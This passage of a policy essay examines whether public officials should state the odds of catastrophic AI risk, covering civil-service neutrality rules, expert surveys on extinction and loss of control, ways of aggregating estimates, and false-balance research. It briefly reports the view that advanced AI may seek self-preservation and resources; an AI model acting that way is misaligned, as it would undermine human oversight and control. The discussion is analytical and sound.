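The best-known American rule on neutrality, the Hatch Act of 1939, bars federal employees from using their office to influence an election and from political activity at work. It defines political activity as activity aimed at the success or failure of a party or a partisan candidate. An official who tells a reporter that AI could kill everyone hasn't broken the law unless they add that people should therefore vote for a particular senator. The president and vice-president are exempt from most of the Act.

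Individual agencies' scientific integrity policies cover factual findings, and generally forbid managers to suppress or alter them for political reasons. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, Donald Trump said that the storm threatened Alabama, and the local weather service office told the public that it didn't. Days later its parent agency, NOAA, put out an unsigned statement criticising the office for speaking in absolute terms that didn't match the forecast probabilities. A National Academy of Public Administration panel found in 2020 that NOAA's acting head had breached the agency's integrity policy. NOAA had cited uncertainty to cover for a president's mistake, so appealing to uncertainty isn't always neutral.

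American government scientists can't rely on free speech law where other protections fall short. The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

In May 2025 Trump signed the executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science". AERA's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Gold Standard Science”* reports that the order commits agencies to science that is, among other things, "communicative of error and uncertainty" and "skeptical of its findings and assumptions". AERA, an association of education researchers, adds that Trump wanted agencies to return to the integrity policies of his first term, undoing the updates they made under Joe Biden.

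The White House order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* also directs agencies to rely on "highly unlikely" and overly precautionary scenarios only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent to the decision. It criticizes agencies' use of RCP 8.5, a climate scenario with very high emissions that assumes more coal burning by 2100 than some estimates of recoverable coal. Scientists have warned against presenting that scenario as a likely outcome.

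The order's rule on setting aside highly unlikely scenarios is reasonable for the climate scenario RCP 8.5, because you can compare the coal it assumes will be burned with the coal in the ground. There is no similar check on a scenario in which people lose control of AI. An agency can't set aside highly unlikely scenarios until somebody has judged which ones they are, so an office that is neutral about the odds can't apply the rule to AI. Read literally, the order pushes officials towards stating likelihoods. But an appointee could also declare loss of control highly unlikely without much evidence and use the order to drop it. Even a 1 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction would be pertinent to most decisions.

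People disagree about the order mostly because they disagree about who will use it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "sea-change" in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* and approved of its protection for dissenting views. Jules Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists called it a smoke screen for a political agenda in *Trump's Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics* (2025). *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies, disputes Trump's premise that confidence in scientists is collapsing. The critics' best point is that a senior appointee in each agency oversees alleged violations. The protection for dissent could shelter a government scientist who thinks AI is more dangerous than the White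 House does, but it could also help someone who wants equal space for a fringe view.

The White House science office sent agencies instructions for carrying out the order in June 2025. The US Department of Commerce presents the order as a way to rebuild trust through rigorous and transparent research. The department includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the closest American counterpart to AISI, so the order applies to the officials who test advanced models. It binds agencies but not the president, so Trump, who signed it, did not violate it when he called talk of AI risk a hoax without mentioning uncertainty.

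### The European Union

EU officials are somewhat freer to speak than British ones, who need approval to publish something about their work. The EU's Staff Regulations give officials a right to freedom of expression, provided they respect the principles of loyalty and impartiality. An official who wants to publish something about the EU's work must notify the institution first. The institution then has 30 working days to object, and to do so it must show that publication could seriously prejudice the EU's legitimate interests. If it doesn't reply in time, the official can go ahead.

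The EU's AI Act goes further by letting a scientific panel of independent experts send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The panel has to set out the facts and its reasons. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

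A qualified alert comes close to an institutional judgement, since the panel says what it suspects and why, and leaves the response to others. But an alert has to concern a particular model, so it suits a worry about one company's new release much better than a worry about the whole industry drifting towards recursive self-improvement. The panel sends its alerts to the AI Office, and the article of the Act that establishes alerts doesn't require anyone to publish them, so the panel may have issued one even if none has been announced.

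### The limits that officials describe

Written rules don't explain all of officials' reticence about catastrophic risk. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, some as civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission, and others for companies or civil society groups. The interviewees talked mostly about incentives and vocabulary.

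One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, who would think it "too far out", and that talk of "tail end risk mitigation" would probably be better received. Another, who had left the civil service, hoped to one day tell a four-star general about working on existential risk without looking like a "doomsday prepper". A third, in an intergovernmental body, said that international civil servants respond to member states' mandates, the 24-hour news cycle and rival agencies, and have little incentive to look at risk.

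The researchers found their sixteen interviewees through contacts, so the sample can't represent officials in general. The interviews also took place in 2019 and 2020, when far fewer people had heard that AI might cause human extinction. The phrase "tail end risk mitigation" still shows how an official can be quite worried and sound bland. Nobody ordered that interviewee to be neutral. The wording suits a meeting with people who control budgets, but a member of the public would not guess that it referred to mass death.

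### Why anyone wants officials to be neutral

Most of these rules rest on the idea of "neutral competence", which the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman named in 1956 as one of the values that Americans had built their government around, alongside representativeness and executive leadership. He meant that officials should do their work expertly and by objective standards, whoever is in power. A house surveyor is neutral in much the same way, since she favours neither the buyer nor the seller and tells both about any damp she finds.

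The philosopher Joseph Heath argues in *The Machinery of Government* (2020) that civil servants can't avoid using their own judgement, because laws and ministers' instructions never settle everything. He thinks they owe citizens the neutrality of a liberal state, which doesn't favour one person's idea of a good life over another's. This neutrality applies to judgements about how much risk is acceptable, but not to estimates of how large the risk is.

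Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, offers a more practical guide in *The Honest Broker* (2007), where he describes four roles that a scientist can play:

- A pure scientist publishes research and takes no part in decisions.
- A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions.
- An issue advocate argues for a particular choice.
- An honest broker sets out the range of choices, so that others can decide.

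Pielke thinks the pure scientist and the arbiter do well when people share a goal and the science is fairly certain, as when a tornado is approaching and everyone wants to live. When values conflict or the science is very uncertain, facts won't settle the matter, and scientists should advocate openly or broker honestly. AI catastrophe has features of both cases. Nearly everyone wants to avoid it, but the uncertainty is enormous and people disagree about what to give up. Pielke's categories also leave out the unprompted warnings that AISI's directors gave. An arbiter waits for a question, but a warning is most useful before anybody has thought to ask. Still, none of the four roles involves hiding one's view of the evidence.

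There is a serious democratic argument for officials keeping their own estimates of the risk private. Voters can remove a minister but not the director of a research institute, who speaks with the authority of the state. People who believe the chance of extinction is one in ten will accept almost any policy that promises to lower it, so an official who supplies that estimate has gone a long way towards choosing the policy. An official with strong feelings could also bias the estimate without noticing. And once officials take part in the political argument, the next government will want its own people in their jobs, and the country will lose experts whom both sides could trust.

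But voters will form a view whether or not officials help them. If AISI stays silent, people will get their estimates of the risk from company researchers, campaigners and a president who talks about hoaxes. Silence also favours existing government policy. Even when AISI is silent in public, its scientists usually keep telling ministers what they think. Voters then don't know what ministers were told and can't judge whether they acted sensibly on it.

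The democratic argument gives AISI's staff a good reason not to campaign for a treaty, and not to present their personal estimates of the risk as the institute's. It is a much weaker argument against the institute publishing its own judgement. If the institute can choose when to publish, it could still choose the week before a vote, but a fixed timetable would remove most of that worry.

### Who decides what gets published

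AISI has no timetable of that kind for publishing its view of the odds, and no clear right to publish it. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham had asked the institute to publish its November letter. If he had kept the letter private, the directors would have had no proper way to release it themselves. A journalist could have requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, but departments can withhold policy advice when they judge that the public interest favours secrecy.

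This is a reason to be less confident that the public would hear bad news from AISI. Burnham wanted to call for international guardrails, and the letter helped him. We don't know what would have happened to a letter that embarrassed him, or to one that said the danger was smaller than he had claimed. The UK government's guidelines tell departments to publish scientific evidence as soon as possible and to explain decisions that seem to go against it, but they leave the publishing to departments.

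The Science Media Centre, which puts journalists in touch with scientists, argues that independent scientific committees should announce their findings separately from government, because the present system leaves "too much room for findings to be obscured or politicised". In Canada, an earlier government apparently stopped its scientists from talking to the media and in some cases to other scientists. A writer in the Canadian magazine Policy Options thought the government was justified in restricting contact with the media but not with other scientists, because publicly funded science needs peer review. That distinction is hard to apply in AI, where researchers communicate with each other mostly through papers that anyone can read online.

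Britain already gives some offices the right to publish unwelcome news. Its official statisticians decide when to release their figures, so a minister can't delay bad unemployment numbers until after an election. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the country's fiscal forecaster, is a better comparison because it deals in predictions. A 2011 Act requires it to publish forecasts at least twice a year, gives it a right to the government information it needs, and bars it from considering what alternative policies would do. Its forecasts are uncertain and often wrong, and governments of both main parties have had to plan their budgets around them.

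An AISI with similar powers could publish its judgement of the risk whether or not the prime minister found it useful. But it would have much less evidence for its forecasts than economists, who have decades of data on recessions. A right to publish also wouldn't guarantee that AISI gave odds. Parliament told the Office for Budget Responsibility what to forecast, and MPs would probably have to write the question into law if they wanted AISI to estimate the chance of losing control of AI by 2040.

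## How far the experts disagree

Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe span almost the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists some by well-known people. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance below 0.01 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, says 10 to 20 per cent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99.9 per cent.

A list like this shows that experts disagree, but not how many hold views near each extreme. People get onto it by saying something quotable, so a researcher who thinks the chance is 2 per cent and rarely mentions it won't appear. Some of the people listed are also estimating only the chance of extinction, while others include a permanent loss of power. To report proportions, an official needs a survey that asked many researchers the same question.

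### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the most quoted survey. In October 2023 its staff wrote to every researcher they could find contact details for who had published in the past year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered payment for taking part. Of the roughly 20,000 people contacted, 2,778 took part (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

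The respondents estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question.

| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
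| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by all routes together. Yet the mean estimate was higher among people asked about loss of control, and the difference is probably too large to be chance. Perhaps naming a cause makes a disaster easier to picture. No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version of the question, but the inconsistency casts doubt on treating the figures as measurements.

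All respondents also answered a more general question. Assuming that machines would some day do every task better and more cheaply than people, they divided 100 per cent probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. For the worst outcome, with human extinction as the example, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 9 per cent, and 38 per cent of respondents gave it at least 10 per cent.

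On that question, 68 per cent of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to the worst outcomes. An official could truthfully say that most AI researchers expect advanced AI to turn out well, or that most see at least a 5 per cent chance of something as bad as extinction, but either statement alone would mislead.

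These answers date from 2023, and AI Impacts has published no newer ones. A reanalysis on its blog in December 2024 and the peer-reviewed paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025 both use the 2023 data. The group surveyed researchers again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for what researchers think. The 241 language models it tested on the same question gave an average of about 10 per cent. An official shouldn't count the models as extra experts, because they learned from human writing, including people's estimates of the risk.

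It is hard to say which way opinion has moved since the 2023 survey. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT came out, researchers brought forward by 13 years the date by which they gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task. Their answers on extinction hardly changed. The mean on the undated question rose from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent and the median stayed at 5. Researchers can therefore come to expect AI sooner without becoming much more worried about it, so an official shouldn't assume that three years of fast progress have pushed the numbers up.

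### Whether the survey exaggerates the risk

In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American article, several AI researchers said they distrusted the results of the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought they took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk, and that some made respondents assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the conferences on AI ethics. Others noted that some of AI Impacts' funding came from backers of effective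 altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

Dietterich's complaint about the built-in assumption applies to the general question but not to the three versions of the extinction question, which refer to "future AI advances" without assuming how far they go. The general question had the lowest mean answer of the four, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the answers. Van Erven is right that three of the four questions name no mechanism, but people gave higher answers when AI Impacts did name one.

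The funding and the topic matter most if they affected who replied. Only 15 per cent of the researchers replied, and if the worried ones were more likely to do so, the results would overstate the worry. AI Impacts points out that its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. In 2022 the group also tried different logos and affiliations on its invitations, and response rates hardly differed.

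The most persuasive answer to the concern that people who fear extinction were more likely to take the survey comes from the respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. That fear is unlikely to have led them to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey, and their median was also 5 per cent.

Some bias could remain, but it would have to be very large to change the finding that many researchers see a substantial risk. Even if researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the 47 per cent in the survey would still correspond to about 23 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to.

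Mitchell's objection to the choice of conferences is harder to answer, because even a careful invitation can't reveal the views of people who never received it. AI ethics researchers tend to focus on present harms such as discrimination, so including them might well have lowered the figures. She also suspected that junior people were more likely to reply, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers.

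AI Impacts concedes a different weakness. Its question covers both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. The group suspects that many were thinking little about literal extinction. Headlines in January 2024 that said researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore went further than the data. An official who repeats the figure should also mention disempowerment.

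### Asking other people, or asking differently

A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 (date from the team's first report, *Visions, values, voices*, 2025). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) call it probably the largest survey of its kind in *What are AI researchers worried about?* The team asked an open question about researchers' worries, and few named extinction. Karanam, a member of the team, concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests they are not concerned about it.

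That conflicts with the AI Impacts results less than it seems to, because people answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may well list deepfakes first because they already exist. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 per cent said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and many of the same people put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent. Answers to the open question are a good guide to researchers' priorities but not to their estimates of likelihood.

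Each survey has critics, including the team that ran the other. AI Impacts says that the University College London team had a 4 per cent response rate, excluded a fifth of completed surveys and did not explain clearly how it chose whom to ask. AI Impacts is a rival, but readers can check these criticisms.

Forecasters put the risk lower than AI researchers do. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues summarise, Ezra Karger and his co-authors asked AI experts and 88 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent and the AI experts' was 3 per cent. Karger's team asked only about extinction, which probably explains part of the gap between their experts' 3 per cent and the 5 per cent that AI Impacts found a year later.

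The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers for two possible worlds:

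- If progress is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100.
- If progress is rapid, so that by 2030 AI can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

Splitting the question this way is an improvement, because two experts who seem to disagree about danger may only disagree about the speed of progress. But the official still needs to know how likely rapid and slow progress are to get a single figure. If rapid progress has a 25 per cent chance and the alternative is slow progress, the risk by 2100 is roughly 4 per cent. If rapid progress has a 75 per cent chance, the risk is about 8 per cent.

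That missing probability has already caused a reporting error. In 2025, *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, said the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance. A reader objected that the panel had answered a different question, and the institute corrected the statement. If forecasting specialists can make this mistake, so can a press officer working to a deadline.

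The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups on the panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 higher in spring 2026 than they had nine months earlier. The superforecasters' ratings rose about twice as much as the experts'. These ratings measure the size of AI's impact, which could be good or bad. Still, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent estimate dates from 2022, and the reasons for it may no longer hold.

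Estimates depend as much on what counts as a catastrophe as on which experts are asked. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025 and gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. That is far higher than 0.08 or even 1 per cent by the same year. But according to the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms, so a bad enough year for cybercrime could qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also gave high odds for smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The superforecasters, who had thought extinction very unlikely, put the chance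 at 70 per cent.

At the other extreme are groups that were already worried about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question as AI Impacts to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject, and their mean answer before it started was 50.5 per cent. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not just AI. Their median was 25 per cent and their mean 34, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. All of them had been invited to a meeting about existential risk.

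| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Expert panel, slow progress | 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
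| Expert panel, rapid progress | 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | By early 2026 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 40–60% |

An official could accurately quote the top of this table to reassure people or the bottom to frighten them. The AI safety leaders have thought about the problem more than almost anyone, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. The superforecasters have the best records, though on questions that resolve in months or a few years. I would not want an official to pick one group. It is probably fairest to give the researchers' figure and say that the superforecasters' estimates are lower and the safety specialists' are higher.

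### Why the experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who work on AI, most of them academics, out of 1,090 emailed. Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents see AI as a tool that people can control, and tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always switch them off. Others see advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and they are much more worried.

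The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the concern. Across the whole sample, 63 per cent knew at most the name of one of these ideas, "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with almost any goal will seek things like resources and self-preservation because those help with most goals.

Field's data can't show that the sceptics would worry more if they read more, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject than people who doubt the risk. His sample is also small, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The safety researchers, who were among the worried, knew slightly less about the harder parts of machine learning.

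Ignorance does not explain every disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts from opposite camps to find out why they differed. The concerned camp put the risk at 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12 per cent. The sceptics had volunteered to spend weeks debating AI risk with people who fear it, so they probably already knew of arguments such as instrumental convergence.

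More than three-quarters of Field's respondents thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a point of agreement that an official could use. Although 43 per cent also thought that people overstate those risks, it is reasonable to hold both views, since someone can think that newspapers exaggerate the risks and still want engineers to take them seriously.

### Turning many answers into one

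Suppose an official consults only five experts, who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent. The official could reasonably combine these estimates in at least three ways.

The mean is the sum divided by five, which is 15.2 per cent. The median is the middle answer, 5 per cent.

To find the geometric mean of odds, you turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 20 per cent becomes 0.25 and 50 per cent becomes 1. You then multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root, which is about 0.042. Turning that back into a probability gives about 4.0 per cent.

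Each method suits a different view of what the experts know. The mean is right if you think one of the five has the correct probability and you have no idea which. The geometric mean of odds treats each expert as having some of the evidence. If all five learn the same new fact, it also gives the same answer whether they update before you combine their views or you update afterwards. The median mostly stops experts at the extremes from having too much influence.

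You can see the differences by changing one expert's mind:

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| The most worried expert goes from 50% to 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| The least worried goes from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 15.2% | 5% | 1.0% |

High estimates strongly affect the mean, but it barely changes with how confident the sceptics are. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to a confident sceptic, and if one expert answers zero, the whole group's figure becomes zero. This is a problem for AI risk because some researchers do answer zero and may just mean "very small".

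An official can defend saying "experts put the chance at 15 per cent", "experts put it at 5 per cent" or "experts disagree", but these will leave listeners with very different impressions. Fifteen per cent is roughly the chance of rolling a six, and 5 per cent is one in twenty. "Experts disagree" gives no number, and some listeners will take it to mean that there is little to worry about.

Real survey answers gave almost exactly the same figures as the invented example. On the AI Impacts question with no date, the same 1,321 answers had a mean of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5 per cent, because a minority gave very high answers. So a journalist can report 5 per cent and a campaigner 16 per cent from the same survey. Neither figure shows how unsure the individual experts are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes only about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement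 between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

The official can avoid choosing a way to summarise the estimates by saying how many experts gave each answer: "Of five experts, two say 1 per cent or less, one says 5, and two say 20 or more." This takes a few seconds longer to say, but only this version lets a listener work out the others.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

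The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, however well anyone combines them, because they see no good basis for making such estimates.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but there is no comparable set of past cases for a species building machines more intelligent than itself. Astronomers can give odds for an asteroid strike that has never happened because they have a tested theory of how asteroids move, but there is no such theory of how advanced AI will behave. That leaves personal judgement, and we can't use track records to decide whose judgement to trust, because nobody has one for predicting extinctions.

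Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. Over 100 similar cases, you would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one catastrophe if the first is right and about 10 per cent if the second is, so their track records would start to show who was better. With AI there is only one case. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, both forecasters will look sensible, even though one of them was ten times too high or too low.

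There is also experimental evidence for the worry. Grace and colleagues describe a study by Karger's team in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and who answered in the form "1 in X", gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others did. If the format of a question can change answers that much, people may not have a probability in mind at all.

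AI Impacts doubts that its respondents were confused in this way. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels that they should write a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. The researchers who had thought most about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest, whereas you would expect much lower ones if reflection corrected the mistake. This is a decent defence of the claim that respondents meant what they wrote, but it doesn't show that their forecasts were accurate, and Grace and her colleagues say the forecasts are probably not reliable.

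They publish the numbers anyway because guessing is unavoidable. A government that hurries a technology along is betting that it is fairly safe, and one that restricts it is betting that it isn't. The only choice is whether to state the guess, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is minister. They add that even rough numbers refute the old claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction.

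A government may also not need a precise estimate of the risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a planner who cares about human welfare and weighs the enormous growth that advanced AI might bring against the chance that it wipes out humanity. They find that, under a wide range of assumptions, the planner should pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk. The planner will risk extinction for growth only if extra wealth keeps adding to people's welfare without limit.

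LeCun's estimate is below 0.01 per cent, but even a 0.01 per cent risk to eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths, and governments spend a lot of money to prevent disasters of that size. Hinton's 10 per cent would mean 800 million expected deaths. A government that believed him might stop the largest training runs, while one that believed LeCun would probably just fund more research. So the exact probability matters a lot for how much to give up, even if it doesn't change whether to act. The argument from expected deaths is also suspicious because it still works when the probability is tiny, so it could be used to demand money for any sufficiently terrible story.

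Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason not to base a decision for or against a ban on the difference between 4 per cent and 8 per cent. It is a weaker reason for officials to say nothing. An official who reports that about half of the researchers in a 2023 AI Impacts survey put the risk at 5 per cent or more is describing researchers' opinions, which a survey can measure even though nobody can measure the risk itself. The claim could be wrong if the sample is biased, but that is an ordinary problem with surveys.

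An institutional judgement is harder to defend, because an office that says "we think it is about 5 per cent" is making a claim about the world without a reference class, a tested model or a track record. The office could instead give a wide range and admit low confidence in it, for example "somewhere between 0.1 and 20 per cent, and we wouldn't be shocked to be wrong". Even with a range this wide, the office would be rejecting both the president's "hoax" and Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent, and telling people that the government doesn't know the answer, which many of them may not realise.

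The objection also applies to reassuring claims. Rishi Sunak had no more past cases to go on when he called loss of control one of the "most unlikely" outcomes than Hinton had for his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. Officials who refuse to call the risk high because the numbers are unreliable would also have to stop calling it low.

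## What giving both sides equal weight does to an audience

An official who doesn't want to estimate the risk can instead just quote a worried expert and a relaxed one. This misleads people on questions that scientists have settled, even though it sounds fair. Audiences who hear one expert from each side think that experts agree less than they do, even when they are shown exactly how many experts are on each side.

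Most tests of giving both sides equal weight have been about vaccines, climate change and economics. Experts really do disagree about AI catastrophe, so quoting one from each side harms listeners' understanding in a different way. They learn that a disagreement exists but have to guess how big it is.

### How two voices become an even split

Suppose a radio programme gives four minutes to a climate scientist who says that people are heating the planet, and four minutes to a guest who says they aren't. A listener who doesn't know the subject can't judge the arguments, so she goes by the number of guests on each side and concludes that experts are about evenly divided. Because she relies on experts for her own view, she becomes less sure that people are heating the planet, and then less worried about it. Skeptical Science's *Reasons to avoid false balance and fake debates* describes the impression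 people take away as "an ongoing 50:50 debate".

When a producer invites a second guest because he disagrees with the first, the listener learns how the producer chooses guests and almost nothing about climate science. Their disagreement would be good evidence of a divided field if the producer had picked them at random. About 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that people are causing the warming, so two randomly chosen ones would disagree only about 6 per cent of the time, compared with half the time in an evenly split field.

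People are bad at allowing for this kind of selection. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) describes an earlier experiment in which participants saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard. They knew that the researchers had picked him for his unusual cruelty, but they still generalised from him to other guards.

Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, suggests other causes. Two labelled sides may lead people to sort the experts into two camps and shift their estimates towards the midpoint. The disagreement itself may also make people unsure about the whole subject. He designed his experiments to test whether the effect exists, not what causes it, and he thinks it probably has several causes.

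David Rapp, a psychologist at Northwestern University, told ScienceBlog that when people hear seemingly equal sides, they may doubt that experts agree, get confused about what is true, or prefer the more soothing side.

Journalists also have a motive for presenting a question as open when the answer is clear. A reporter who states a firm conclusion can look like a spokesman for whoever benefits from it, so it feels safer to write that the evidence is mixed. A company or campaign group can exploit this by always having someone available to disagree. Officials who worry about sounding like a mouthpiece for AI companies, or for the activists who oppose them, have the same motive.

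American newspapers once often gave both sides equal weight when they covered global warming. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles that four leading papers ran between 1988 and 2002, and found that about 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to the warming and the view that it is entirely natural. Lucy McAllister, Maxwell Boykoff and others later examined 4,856 articles published in five countries from 2005 to 2019 and judged about 90 per cent of them accurate on the human contribution, so journalists can drop the habit. Counting articles doesn't show how readers responded to them, and measuring that takes experiments.

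### What readers conclude

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly gave 327 people one of four news articles. One made claims for and against the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Another made only the claims against a link, a third only the claims for it, and the fourth covered a different topic. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided.

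Readers of the balanced article were less certain, and their belief that experts were divided statistically accounted for this. The result fits the chain of inference in the radio example, but Dixon and Clarke did not change that belief separately, so they could not prove that it came first. They ran a similar experiment on 320 undergraduates in *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013). In an interview with the European Science-Media Hub (2021), the psychologist Philipp Schmid cited their work as showing that balanced reports can also make people less willing to vaccinate a future child.

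Koehler tested whether readers went wrong only because nobody told them how many experts were on each side. He recruited 402 Americans online, showed each of them one of four statements that a panel of leading economists had judged, and gave everyone the numbers. The economists mostly agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93 per cent accepted that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent rejected it. They were divided on the other two. For example, 38 per cent accepted that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 per cent rejected it.

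All the participants saw these percentages. Some also saw two short comments, labelled to show that one came from an economist who agreed and the other from one who didn't. People who saw the comments thought economists agreed less on the carbon tax and the other consensus statement, and they were less likely to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The effect was modest, explaining about 3 per cent of the variation in perceived agreement that other factors didn't explain. The comments made little difference on the two divisive statements.

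Koehler had found something similar with film reviews. In three experiments with 195, 300 and 301 people, everybody saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films, and some also saw the best and worst review. Those who saw the two reviews were worse at telling the widely praised films from the mediocre ones. The effects were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between one person's answer and the average. The largest was in the experiment where Koehler made people rate each review, so that they had to read it.

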